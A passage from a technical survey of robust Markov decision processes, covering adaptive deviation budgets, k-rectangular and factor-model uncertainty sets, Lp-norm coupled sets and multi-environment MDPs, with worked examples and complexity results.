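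The problem is easier if only the rewards can deviate. Deviations then don't affect how often a policy visits each state, so in the worst case the rewards fall at the D states where the policy would lose most. Mannor and colleagues show how to find the best randomised policy in polynomial time, but Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two stages and a single deviation.

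As in the earlier coin-toss example, randomising can improve the guarantee, here by an arbitrarily large factor. Wu and colleagues still see reasons to avoid it, because pedestrians would find it harder to predict a self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations.

### Faults the agent can see

In the adaptive version, nature decides at each step whether to deviate, after seeing the current state and the agent's action. The agent learns after each step whether nature deviated, so it can respond too. If an action can lead to either of two states and nature has one deviation left, nature can wait and disrupt whichever state the process reaches. In the non-adaptive version, it would have to pick one in advance.

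The budget now limits the number of steps with a deviation, and the same state may behave differently on different visits. This fits temporary disturbances such as storms better than permanent damage, because a door that stays broken for 30 visits would use 30 units of the budget.

Dynamic programming works again once the state includes the number of deviations used so far, or equivalently the number d that nature has left. Let P₀ be the nominal kernel and Vₜ(s, d) the best total reward that the agent can guarantee from step t onwards. When nature has no deviations left, the ordinary Bellman equation applies:

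Vₜ(s, 0) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P₀(s, a, s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′, 0) ]

For d ≥ 1, nature can follow the nominal kernel and keep its budget, or deviate and spend one unit:

Vₜ(s, d) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min( N, M ) ]

N = Σ P₀(s, a, s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′, d)

M = min over u in U(s, a) of Σ u(s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′, d − 1)

The value after the last step is zero, and dynamic programming computes the earlier values backwards from there. Grand-Clément and colleagues had shown that dynamic programming over the original states works in general only for rectangular sets. The enlarged model is rectangular because the remaining budget, which is the only link between nature's choices at different steps, is now part of the state.

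The enlarged model has |S|(D + 1) states. With 1,000 original states and a budget of 15 deviations, that is 16,000 states, compared with the 7 × 10³² groups of faults in the non-adaptive version. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which nature also has a position for each combination of state, remaining budget and action, which adds 32,000 positions if there are two actions. Mannor and colleagues give a running time proportional to T · D · |S| · |A| · (|S| + C), where T is the number of steps and C is the cost of finding the worst distribution for one state and action.

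The two versions can give very different answers. In both six-vertex graphs, an adaptive nature with a single deviation makes an accident certain, because it can see where the process starts before deviating. The adaptive version is easy to solve partly because it does not require finding where a fixed set of faults would do the most harm.

Mannor and colleagues extend the method to processes with no fixed end and to deviations of different sizes. A small deviation uses a fraction of a unit of the budget, in proportion to how far it moves from the nominal probabilities towards the edge of the local set. The remaining budget is no longer a whole number, so the computer has to round it to a grid, which makes the answer approximate.

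### A drone flight with one storm

A drone flies a mission in two legs, and a storm can strike at most one of them. It finishes the first leg with a low battery with probability 0.1 in normal weather and 0.5 in a storm. On the second leg it can land directly or take a sheltered route, with the following accident risks:

| Battery | Direct, normal weather | Direct, storm | Sheltered, any weather |
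|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The calculation starts with the second leg. If a storm is still possible, the drone should take the sheltered route, with a risk of 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the battery. If the storm has already happened, it should land directly, with a risk of 0 or 0.2. Nature then has two options on the first leg:

- Save the storm: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12
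- Use the storm now: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The worst-case risk is therefore 0.12, compared with 0.02 with no storms and 0.20 if storms could strike both legs. Besides the battery level, the best policy needs only one extra bit, which records whether the storm has happened. It needs this bit because the drone should take a different route with the same battery once the storm has passed.

### The inventory experiment

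Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive version on a simulated shop that holds up to 20 items. Each day the shop orders stock at 5 per item, sells it at 50 and gets an average of 10 customers. Holding n items costs 2n², and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². A deviation is a rush, a day when 20 customers arrive at once.

They computed policies for a 100-day period with different budgets, from no rushes to a rush every day. They then tested the policies in 100,000 simulated runs for each of three daily probabilities of a rush, with rushes occurring independently. With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as the best policy computed with knowledge of the probability. The policies computed for no rushes or for a rush every day earned less.

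The comparison measures average profit, and a budget that maximises average profit may be too small for a safety guarantee. For example, if there is a 5% chance of a rush each day, the expected number in 100 days is five, but about 38% of 100-day periods have more than five. The limit would have to be nine to hold with at least 95% probability.

The shop can also recognise rushes fairly reliably, which the adaptive version requires. If the number of customers follows the Poisson distribution used in the simulation, an ordinary day has about a 0.35% chance of bringing 20 or more, but there is still a 29% chance that at least one ordinary day in 100 looks like a rush. The shop would then subtract a deviation that never happened and might prepare for too few rushes later.

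### k-rectangular sets

Counting deviations works because the count summarises everything about the past that limits nature's future choices. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) extended this idea to other uncertainty sets that allow only a limited number of such summaries.

When the agent knows the transition probabilities at some of the states outside a group G, the conditional projection onto G is the set of all transition probabilities for G that are compatible with this knowledge and with the uncertainty set U. Different knowledge can produce different projections. U is k-rectangular if no group of states has more than k different conditional projections. Each projection may still contain infinitely many possible transition probabilities, since k limits only the number of different projections.

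For a rectangular set, k = 1, because knowing the probabilities at some states reveals nothing about the others. For a set with a budget of D deviations, the probabilities at other states matter only because they determine how many deviations are left. That number can be anything from 0 to D, so k = D + 1. In the drone example, k = 2 because a storm is either still possible or not.

Many sets with shared parameters are not k-rectangular for any finite k. In the earlier example with risk p on the left and 1 − p on the right, the left risk determines the right risk. Each value of p leaves a different set of possibilities, so there are infinitely many conditional projections.

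To solve a k-rectangular problem, the agent adds the current conditional projection x to the state. The Bellman equation becomes

Vₜ(s, x) = max over a of inf over P(s) in x of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, x′) ]

where P(s) contains the transition probabilities for every action in s, and x′ is the set of possibilities that remain for later states once P(s) is known. The enlarged model has at most k|S| states. Unions, intersections and products of k-rectangular sets are also k-rectangular for some finite k, although it may be larger.

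Grand-Clément points out that k can become too large to be useful. Suppose U is a union of 20 rectangular sets. Each observation may rule out some of them, so the state space may need a separate copy for each possible combination of remaining sets, up to 2²⁰ − 1, or just over a million.

The method also requires three assumptions:

- The process ends after a fixed number of steps.
- It visits each state at most once. An engineer can arrange this by making a separate copy of each state for every step, so 1,000 states and 100 steps become 100,000 states.
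- After each step, the agent learns the transition probabilities that nature chose, for all actions in the state it has just left.

Making separate copies changes what the budget means, because a fault that lasts several steps then counts as several deviations. Grand-Clément also considers it unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to processes that never end, since visiting each state at most once would require infinitely many states.

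### When the agent cannot see the deviation

The third assumption is the most demanding. An agent usually sees only the next state, and the same next state can occur under many different distributions. Grand-Clément regards this as a fundamental difference from ordinary robust MDPs and notes that an agent without this information cannot work out x, so it cannot follow the optimal policy.

Mannor and colleagues describe two situations where the assumption is reasonable. A deviation may come with a clear external signal, such as a stock market crash or a storm that a helicopter pilot can see. Or it may lead to outcomes that almost never occur under the nominal probabilities, like the rushes in the shop.

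In other cases, the certificate can be wrong. Suppose the drone has no weather sensor and a storm strikes on the first leg. The battery level is weak evidence of a storm, because a low battery also occurs in 10% of flights without one. If the drone assumes that the storm is still to come, it takes the sheltered route, and its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, which exceeds the certified limit of 0.12.

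No other policy would restore that limit. The lowest risk a drone without a sensor can guarantee is 0.16. The drone achieves this by always taking the sheltered route when its battery is good, and by landing directly four times out of five when its battery is low.

Statistical tests can detect abnormal behaviour, but they need repeated observations. Lim, Xu and Mannor, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that sees only the next state and the reward. Some state-action pairs have fixed but unknown probabilities, while an adversary controls others and can change them at every visit. The agent initially treats every pair as fixed. It flags a pair as adversarial when the outcomes after n visits are worse in total than its estimates predicted by more than

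5T √( nS · ln(4SATτ²/δ) )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the length of an episode, τ the total number of steps so far and δ the permitted probability of error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each visit can add at most T to the shortfall. With 10 states, two actions, 10-step episodes, 10,000 steps so far and δ = 0.05, the test cannot flag a pair until the agent has tried it about 7,000 times.

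Lim and colleagues prove that the agent's total loss, compared with the best worst-case policy chosen knowing which pairs are adversarial, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. This is useful for a system that can tolerate early failures, but a drone that meets at most one storm per flight cannot use such a test to tell mid-flight whether the storm has already happened.

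Certification doesn't need to assume that the agent can see deviations if the policy ignores how many have occurred. The policy's own action then replaces the maximum over actions in the adaptive equations, and only nature keeps track of the budget. The calculation still takes polynomial time. For example, if the drone takes the sheltered route when its battery is good and lands directly when it is low, its certified risk is 0.17, so it would meet a limit of 0.18 without a weather sensor.

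The same calculation gives a sound certificate for faults fixed in advance, provided that the process visits each state at most once. An adaptive nature can carry out any fixed plan, so its worst case is at least as bad, and the certificate may be too pessimistic. If the process can return to a state with a permanent fault, a budget of D steps may be too small to cover D faulty states, and the method could certify an unsafe policy.

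## Shared factors and norm bounds

A budget of deviations links states only through the number of deviations left. Two other families of coupled sets also have compact descriptions. In a factor model, the transitions in every state depend on the same few unknown distributions. In a norm-bounded model, a single limit applies to the total distance between the true kernel and its estimate. Certification can be tractable in both families, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

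### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) motivate *Robust Markov Decision Process* with an example from medicine, in which the state is a patient's health condition and the action is a treatment. Genetics, demographics and the physiology of a disease affect how health changes in every condition, so an error in one estimated transition probability tends to come with errors in the others. Goh and colleagues had already used this kind of model in a cancer screening study, but did not look for the best policy.

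A factor is a probability distribution over next states. With r factors w₁, …, wᵣ, the transition probabilities are

P(s, a, s′) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′)

The weights u are known, non-negative and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Only the factors are uncertain. One can picture each step as picking factor i with probability uᵢ(s, a), then drawing the next state from wᵢ.

The uncertainty set is r-rectangular if nature can choose each factor from its own set, independently of the other factors. This independence is essential because the factor form alone does not make the problem easier. Goyal and Grand-Clément point out that any uncertainty set can be written as a factor model with one factor for each state-action pair.

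For example, suppose a hospital patient is either stable or unstable, and each day goes well or badly. After a good day, the patient goes home with probability x and is otherwise stable. After a bad day, the patient has an emergency with probability y and is otherwise unstable. Doctors know that 80% of days are good for stable patients and 40% for unstable ones. They know only that x is between 0.2 and 0.5 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The values of x and y are the same whether the patient is stable or unstable, which couples the two states.

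Turning "good day" and "bad day" into states of their own removes the coupling. Let A be the risk of an eventual emergency after a good day and B the risk after a bad one:

A = (1 − x)(0.8A + 0.2B)

B = y + (1 − y)(0.4A + 0.6B)

Each unknown now appears in only one equation. The worst values are x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, which give A ≈ 0.29 and B ≈ 0.66. The worst-case risk is therefore about 37% for a stable patient and 51% for an unstable one.

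The same step works for every r-rectangular set if the rewards depend only on the current state and action. The enlarged model has |S| + r states. The process moves from the original states to the factor states with known probabilities, and each factor state has its own uncertainty set, so the enlarged set is (s,a)-rectangular. Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor becomes √γ. If the factors' sets are polytopes given by inequalities, the linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets certifies a policy in polynomial time. Grand-Clément credits this construction to a 2019 suggestion by Erick Delage.

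Goyal and Grand-Clément had reached a similar result by treating certification as an MDP in which nature makes the decisions. That MDP has only r states, just as the hospital example needs only the two unknowns A and B. For a model with thousands of health states and five factors, it would have five states. They also proved that there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

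### Why this coupling does not change the worst case

In the hospital example, the rectangular hull would allow x and y to differ between stable and unstable patients, but this would not increase the worst-case risk. A lower chance of going home after a good day raises the risk whatever the patient's condition was that morning, so the worst case would have x = 0.2 for both.

The general argument is almost as short. Let V(s′) be the value of each next state. For any state-action pair, the worst average value over the hull is

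u₁(s, a) · min over w₁ of Σ w₁(s′) V(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) · min over wᵣ of Σ wᵣ(s′) V(s′)

The minimisations do not involve s or a, so the same r factors are worst for every state-action pair. Together they form one kernel in the original set. Every stationary policy therefore has the same robust value over the original set and its hull, even though the hull contains many more kernels.

This is one case of the equivalence that Grand-Clément and colleagues proved between certain coupled sets and rectangular ones. It is consistent with the experiments of Goyal and Grand-Clément, in which policies based on factor models did better than policies based on s-rectangular sets, both in the worst case and under the estimated kernel. The s-rectangular sets there cannot have been the hulls of the factor models, because the hulls would have given identical values. The gain must have come from using a smaller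 or better-shaped set. A factor model can still be a sensible way to build such a set, since observations from every state help to estimate each factor.

Making the weights uncertain does not change this result, provided nature can choose them independently for each state-action pair. Nature first picks the worst version of each factor and then, for each pair, puts as much weight as it can on the factors with the lowest average values. One kernel again achieves every minimum. Grand-Clément suggests it may be easier to work with rectangular sets from the start.

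### When rewards depend on the next state

The argument fails if the reward also depends on the next state. Many safety requirements avoid this problem because the penalty for an accident can be attached to the unsafe state. Other hazards come from the transition between states. For example, a motor may be safe at full speed and in reverse, but break if it switches directly from one to the other.

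With such rewards, the same next state can be good when reached from one state and bad from another, so nature's choices conflict again. The example with risk p on the left and 1 − p on the right can be written this way with a single factor. From either starting state, the process moves to "heads" with probability p and to "tails" otherwise. Heads causes an accident if the process started on the left, and tails causes one if it started on the right. As before, the true risk is 1/2 for every p, but the worst-case risk over the hull is 1.

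A one-factor model is about as simple as a coupled set can be, because every state has the same distribution over next states. Grand-Clément nevertheless proves that certification is NP-hard for such models, and he credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The proof starts from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. The question about 300 Facebook friends is an instance of this problem.

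Given a graph with n vertices, build a robust MDP as follows:

- Each vertex is a state with a single action, and there is one additional starting state.
- From every state, the process moves to vertex i with probability pᵢ. Nature can choose any distribution p over the vertices.
- A move from one vertex to another earns 0 if an edge joins them and 1 if not. Staying at the same vertex also earns 1. The first move, out of the starting state, earns 0.
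- The discount factor is 1/2.

After the first move, every reward depends on two independent draws from p, the current vertex and the next one. Its expected value is the probability that no edge joins the two draws:

Q(p) = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise. The discounted weights of these rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the return is exactly Q(p). Nature wants to make it as small as possible.

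If the graph is a single edge, the return is p₁² + p₂², which reaches its minimum of 1/2 when both vertices are equally likely. For a triangle, it is p₁² + p₂² + p₃², with a minimum of 1/3. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the minimum return for any graph is 1/ω, where ω is the size of its largest clique.

To see why, suppose p gives positive probability to two vertices with no edge between them. If nature moves probability from one to the other, Q changes at a constant rate, because the double sum contains no product of these two probabilities and no squares. Nature can therefore move all their probability to one of the two without increasing Q, and can repeat this until the vertices with positive probability form a clique. On a clique of m vertices, Q is the sum of the squared probabilities, which has its minimum of 1/m when they are equal, so the largest clique gives the lowest value.

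Suppose a graph consists of a triangle ABC and a fourth vertex D joined only to C. If all four vertices are equally likely, the return is 1/2. No edge joins A and D, so nature can move D's probability to A, which reduces the return to 3/8. Spreading the probability evenly over the triangle reduces it to 1/3.

Deciding whether the worst-case return is at most 1/k therefore amounts to deciding whether the graph has a clique of k vertices. The rectangular hull can't be used to decide this, because it lets each vertex have its own distribution. The process can then move back and forth along one edge forever and receive no reward, so the worst case over the hull is 0 for every graph with at least one edge.

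The possible answers 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/n are always more than 1/n² apart, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst case to within ε in time polynomial in both the size of the model and 1/ε. A fixed accuracy is easier to reach in these examples. To find the worst case to within 0.1, it is enough to look for cliques of up to ten vertices, since any larger clique contains one of ten. But a graph with 1,000 vertices has about 10²³ groups of ten to check.

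### Why the same rewards are harmless in ordinary MDPs

When the kernel is known, next-state rewards can be converted to rewards that don't depend on the next state. One way is to replace r(s, a, s′) with its average over next states, Σ P(s, a, s′) r(s, a, s′), which doesn't change the value of any policy. Another is to insert an extra state for each transition and attach the reward to that state.

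Neither method works for the one-factor model. The average reward at vertex i is 1 − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ, which depends on nature's choice of p. The process is at vertex i with probability pᵢ, so the return contains products of unknown probabilities, and these products encode the graph. Inserting extra states breaks the factor structure. Vertices 1 and 2 would lead to different extra states even when the next vertex is the same, so each vertex would need its own factor. All n factors would have to use the same p, so they would not be independent.

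For convex s-rectangular sets with known rewards, both methods still work because each state's uncertainty remains separate from the others. They can fail if the rewards are uncertain too, since an average reward is then a product of two unknowns. Grand-Clément proves that certification is NP-hard when the uncertain rewards depend on the next state, even if the rewards and the transition probabilities each come from a convex s-rectangular set. If the uncertain rewards depend only on the current state and action, both certification and synthesis are tractable.

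Next-state rewards also make synthesis harder because stationary policies may no longer be enough. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one factor, in which the next state is the first state with unknown probability p, regardless of the current state. At each step, the agent bets on whether the process will stay or move. A bet on staying pays 0 if right and −1 if wrong, while a bet on moving pays 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The best stationary policy bets on staying two-thirds of the time and loses an average of 1/3 per step, whatever p is.

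An agent with memory can do better by following the stationary policy for two steps, then betting at every later step that the process will go to the first state it reached after the start. That state is weak evidence about p, but using it reduces the average loss to p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed return rises from −3.33 to −2.66. In the factor models where rewards do not depend on the next state, such evidence does not affect the guarantee.

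### One limit on the total change

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lₚ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that contain every kernel within a certain distance β of an estimated kernel P̂. They measure distance with an Lₚ norm, which combines the changes to all the transition probabilities into one number:

‖P − P̂‖ₚ = ( Σ |P(s, a, s′) − P̂(s, a, s′)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

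When the norm's exponent p is 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and when p is 2, it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest single change. At p = ∞, each probability has its own bound and the set is (s,a)-rectangular. For finite p, a large change in one state reduces the changes allowed elsewhere.

Kumar and colleagues argue for these coupled sets by comparing volumes. A ten-dimensional ball fills about 0.25% of the smallest cube around it, and most of the rest lies near the corners, where many probabilities take extreme values at once. But volume doesn't measure how much a certificate would lose, because the worst case depends on how far nature can move the kernel in the most damaging direction.

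A two-state machine illustrates the size of the effect. It earns 1 per step when working and 0 when broken. It is equally likely to start in either state, and its estimated chance of working at the next step is 1/2 from both. With γ = 0.9, its estimated return is 5. Suppose nature can reduce the chance of working at the next step by x if the machine is working now and by y if it is broken. In each row below, β is set so that nature could reduce either chance by 0.1 if it left the other unchanged.

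| Norm | Limit on x and y | Worst x | Worst y | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | x + y ≤ 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.51 |
| L₂ | x² + y² ≤ 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.079 | 4.36 |
| L∞, the hull of both | x ≤ 0.1 and y ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.10 |

With a threshold of 4.3, the machine passes under the L₁ and L₂ limits but fails over the hull. Nature does more damage in the broken state because a machine that stays broken has the same reduced chance of repair at the next step.

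### Splitting the budget

Kumar and colleagues start by dividing β among the state-action pairs, with b(s, a) as the largest change allowed for the pair (s, a). Once nature has fixed b, it can choose each pair's distribution separately, so the remaining set is (s,a)-rectangular. The full set is the union of these rectangular sets over every b with ‖b‖ₚ ≤ β.

There are infinitely many divisions, but the worst kernel for each has a simple form:

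P(s, a, s′) = P̂(s, a, s′) − b(s, a) k(s′)

The vector k describes how probability moves from good next states to bad ones. Its entries add up to 0, and its Lₚ norm is at most 1. Every row changes in the same direction k because the next states have the same values for every row, so the changes differ only in size.

The resulting loss, compared with the return under P̂, has an exact formula:

loss = γ (d · b)(k · v) / (1 + γ k · v_b)

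All the quantities except b and k come from the estimated model. The vector d gives the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and v gives the value of each state. The vector v_b gives the value each state would have if the reward for each action were b(s, a). The loss is large when the agent often visits the altered pairs and the changes move it towards low-value states. The denominator accounts for how the changes affect how often the agent returns to the altered pairs. Kumar and colleagues call this a dual formulation. Certification now means finding the b and k that maximise the loss.

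### Which norms allow a fast answer

For the L₁ norm, the formula gives a simple exact method. If k is fixed, the loss is a ratio of linear functions of b, so it is largest at a corner of the set of divisions, where one state-action pair receives the whole budget. The same reasoning applies to k, and each corner of the set of possible k moves probability from one next state to one other. The worst kernel therefore differs from the estimate in a single row, where it moves β/2 of probability between two next states. With 100 states and two actions, a certifier has to compare about two million kernels, which is easy for a computer. A later version of the work, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (2025), presents what it describes as the first polynomial-time certification algorithm for coupled L₁ sets.

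For the L₂ norm, Kumar and colleagues find the largest loss by bisection. They guess a loss λ, check whether some permitted division b and some k produce a larger loss, and halve the range of possible answers. Twenty rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a million. Each check requires computing the largest value of ‖Eb‖₂ over all permitted b, where E is a matrix computed from λ and the estimated model.

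The maximum is hard to compute because a division of the budget cannot have negative entries. If negative entries were allowed, the maximum would be β times the largest singular value of E, which standard software computes quickly. Kumar and colleagues instead use an approximation based on eigenvectors, which guarantees only about 71% of the true maximum. If the approximation is too low, the algorithm underestimates the loss and may certify an unsafe policy.

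The restriction is unnecessary. If some entries of b are negative, the kernel P̂ − bkᵀ is still within Euclidean distance β of P̂, so it already belongs to the uncertainty set. Allowing such entries therefore cannot make the worst case worse. A certifier can drop the restriction, use the largest singular value at each step, and compute the robust value to any desired number of digits in polynomial time.

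No comparable shortcut exists for other finite values of p. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bisection needs few rounds, but they assume that each round's maximisation can be solved. They also argue that the known hardness proof does not apply, because it relies on many separate linear inequalities, whereas a norm bound is a single constraint. Their argument removes one reason to expect the problem to be hard but does not show that it is easy.

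### Probabilities that would become negative

All these results assume that β is small enough to keep every probability non-negative. The set's definition requires each row to add up to 1 but does not require the entries to be at least 0. If P̂ contains a zero, every positive β violates the assumption, because nature could reduce that entry below zero and increase another entry in the same row.

Most models of physical systems give many transitions zero probability. A robot on a grid of 100 squares can move only to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, so at least 95 of the 100 entries in each row of the transition matrix are zero. An engineer could require impossible transitions to remain impossible, but the formula for the loss would then no longer apply, because its derivation assumes a common direction k and two squares with different neighbours cannot shift probability in the same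 direction. The requirement also adds many linear constraints to the single norm bound, which weakens the argument that the known hardness proof is irrelevant.

### The reported experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the L₂ algorithm, which uses bisection, on models with eight actions and various numbers of states. They gave it and three other methods the same computing time and compared the largest losses each found. Two of the others sampled kernels at random, one from the whole set and the other only from kernels of the form P̂ − bkᵀ. The third used a general-purpose SciPy optimiser to search over b and k. The L₂ algorithm found much larger losses than either sampling method. The SciPy optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

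In a separate test on a problem with 100 variables, the eigenvector approximation found a value of 16.44 in about a thousandth of a second. The SciPy optimiser found 17.19 in 0.28 seconds, so the approximation was at least 4% too low. Random search reached only 11.95 in 0.31 seconds. None of the four methods in the main comparison produces an upper bound on the loss, so the experiments show which method finds bad kernels fastest, but not whether any of them found the worst one.

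## Fixed unknown models, changing models and what the agent observes

Much of the difficulty so far came from uncertainty sets with infinitely many kernels, where the worst kernel can be hard to find. An uncertainty set can also contain only a few kernels. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a treatment guideline that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. Each group has its own kernel, and a patient stays in the same group throughout.

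Certifying a stationary policy against such a list is easy. A computer solves one system of linear equations for each kernel and keeps the lowest value. But the certificate covers only the listed kernels, and the worst case may lie between them, as it did for the robot on the wet floor.

### Two kernels are enough to make synthesis hard

Finding a policy that works under every kernel on the list is NP-hard, even if the list has only two kernels. Raskin and Sankur prove this using the product-partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same product. For example, 2, 3 and 6 can be split this way because 2 × 3 = 6, but 2, 2 and 9 cannot, even though their product is also 36.

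Given such a list, build a process with one stage for each number v:

- At each stage, the agent uses safeguard a or safeguard b.
- Under the first kernel, a fails with probability 1/v and b always fails. Under the second kernel, b fails with probability 1/v and a always fails.
- A safeguard that works ends the process safely. An accident happens only if the safeguards fail at every stage.

Let V be the product of all the numbers. The risk under the first kernel is 1 divided by the product of the numbers where the agent used *a*, and the risk under the second is 1 divided by the product of the rest. The two risks multiply to 1/V, so a fixed sequence of safeguards can keep both at or below 1/√V only if it splits the numbers into two groups with equal products.

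Memory and randomisation do not help here. An agent that is still in the process has seen nothing but failures, so any policy amounts to a random choice among fixed sequences. If a sequence has risk w under the first kernel, its two risks add up to

w + 1/(Vw) ≥ 2/√V

with equality only if w = 1/√V. A random mixture can therefore meet the limit under both kernels only if every sequence in it splits the numbers equally.

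For the list 2, 3 and 6, the agent can use a at the stage for 6 and b at the others, for a risk of 1/6, or about 0.167, under both kernels. For 2, 2 and 9, its lowest achievable risk is 13/72, or about 0.181, which it gets by tossing a coin to choose between using a only at the stage for 9 and using b only there. With a risk limit of 0.17, only the first process has a safe policy. For long lists the limit 1/√V is exponentially small, so this proof does not rule out fast approximate methods.

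Li's *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a different proof of hardness, based on the problem of splitting numbers into groups with equal sums. The proof covers policies that use only the current state and the time. In Li's process the first move reveals the true kernel, so an agent with memory could avoid all later costs. Grand-Clément cites Li for the claim that the problem is NP-hard over all policies, with a discounted return. Raskin and Sankur's construction supports that claim better. Their proof still works with discounting because an accident can happen only at the last stage, so discounting multiplies every risk by the same factor.

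Li also shows that gradual policy improvement can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. In one example, x is the probability of taking the second of two actions at the first step. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, its worst-case cost is the smaller of x and 1 − 2x. At x = 0 the cost is 0, and any small increase in x raises it, but x = 1 gives a cost of −1. This cannot happen with a single known kernel. A method that gets stuck returns a poor policy, but the engineer can still certify that policy correctly by checking both kernels.

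### What an agent gains by learning

In the hardness proof, the agent learns nothing useful before the process ends, but usually it can learn something. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent chooses action a or b in a start state, moves to a good or a bad state, and then returns to the start. Under one kernel, a leads to the good state and b to the bad one, and under the other kernel the two are swapped. Each visit to the good state earns 1, and γ = 0.9.

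The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin every time. It reaches the good state half the time under either kernel, so it guarantees

½ · γ/(1 − γ²) ≈ 2.37

An agent with memory can toss the coin once and see where it ends up. It then knows which kernel is true and goes to the good state on every later trip, which guarantees

γ · (½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) ≈ 4.29

An agent that knew the kernel from the start would earn 4.74, so finding out costs only 0.45.

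This gain disappears if the uncertainty set also contains the mixtures of the two kernels. Under an equal mixture, both actions lead to the good state with probability 1/2, so the agent has nothing to learn and every policy earns 2.37. Replacing a list of kernels with its convex hull is therefore sound, but it can remove the entire benefit of memory.

One observation reveals the true kernel in this example, but in others the evidence accumulates slowly. Raskin and Sankur describe a process in which the agent repeats an action whose outcomes have slightly different probabilities under the two kernels. The process stops at a random moment, and the agent has to guess which kernel is true. The best policy compares how likely the whole record of outcomes is under each kernel. This requires counts that can grow without limit, so no policy with finite memory does equally well.

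### Certain and nearly certain success

Researchers in formal verification call a finite list of kernels a multi-environment MDP. They often ask whether a single policy can reach a target almost surely, meaning with probability 1 under every kernel. Limit-sure success is a weaker requirement that, for every ε > 0, some policy reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε under every kernel.

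Suppose a robot has two keys and does not know which one opens a door. If the wrong key does no harm, the robot can try them in turn and will almost surely get through. If the wrong key jams the lock for good, the robot needs evidence before trying either. Suppose it has a sensor that lights up with probability 0.6 if the first key is right and 0.5 if the second is. The robot can take as many readings as it likes, but no finite number rules out a wrong guess, so success is limit-sure but not almost sure.

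Raskin and Sankur give a sufficient number of readings. If the two probabilities differ by η, the chance of a wrong guess is at most ε after

2 ln(1/ε)/η²

readings. For the robot, a 0.1% chance of error takes 1,382 readings. If the sensor's probabilities differed by 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would take four times as many.

With two kernels, both questions are decidable in polynomial time. Raskin and Sankur's algorithm for almost-sure success first finds, for each kernel separately, the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. It then removes every action that could take the agent outside the states found for both kernels, except into states that reveal the true kernel and allow success under it. If each kernel still allows almost-sure success with the remaining actions, the agent can toss a coin at every step to choose between a policy that works for the first kernel and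 one that works for the second. At any time, there is a fixed positive chance that the next |S| tosses all pick the policy for the true kernel and that the agent reaches the target within those steps. The remaining actions never lead to a state from which success is impossible, so the agent can keep trying.

With more kernels, the agent may have to remember which of them are still possible. For 20 kernels, there are more than a million combinations. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) shows that deciding whether the agent can reach a target almost surely is PSPACE-complete when there can be any number of kernels. The problem is in PSPACE because a kernel that the agent has ruled out never becomes possible again. With K kernels, the set of possible kernels can shrink at most K − 1 times, so an algorithm can examine the combinations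 one after another and reuse its memory.

Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, extended PSPACE-completeness to Rabin objectives, a broader class of goals. These can require, for example, that a robot eventually stops entering a danger zone and keeps returning to its charger forever.

A multi-environment MDP resembles a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives a signal that may not identify the current state. The identity of the true kernel acts as a hidden part of the state, but it never changes, whereas the hidden part in a general POMDP can change at every step. The following results show that this makes a large difference. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) collects most of them and adds algorithms for limit-sure success and for approximate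 thresholds with any number of kernels. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs.

| Can one policy reach the target... | Two kernels | Any finite list | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | in P | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as required? | in P | in PSPACE | undecidable |
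| with probability at least c, give or take ε? | NP-hard but decidable | NP-hard but decidable | undecidable |

In the last row, the algorithm may give either answer if the best policy falls short of c by less than ε. Checking a requirement such as "the risk must be at most 0.1%" is a problem of this kind, so the fast algorithms for two kernels do not help with most numerical safety limits. The known method for approximate thresholds uses doubly exponential memory.

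### A kernel that changes over time

Wind, traffic and wear can change while the agent acts. A model can represent this by having nature choose a new kernel from U at every step. Grand-Clément distinguishes three versions, which differ in what information nature's choice can depend on.

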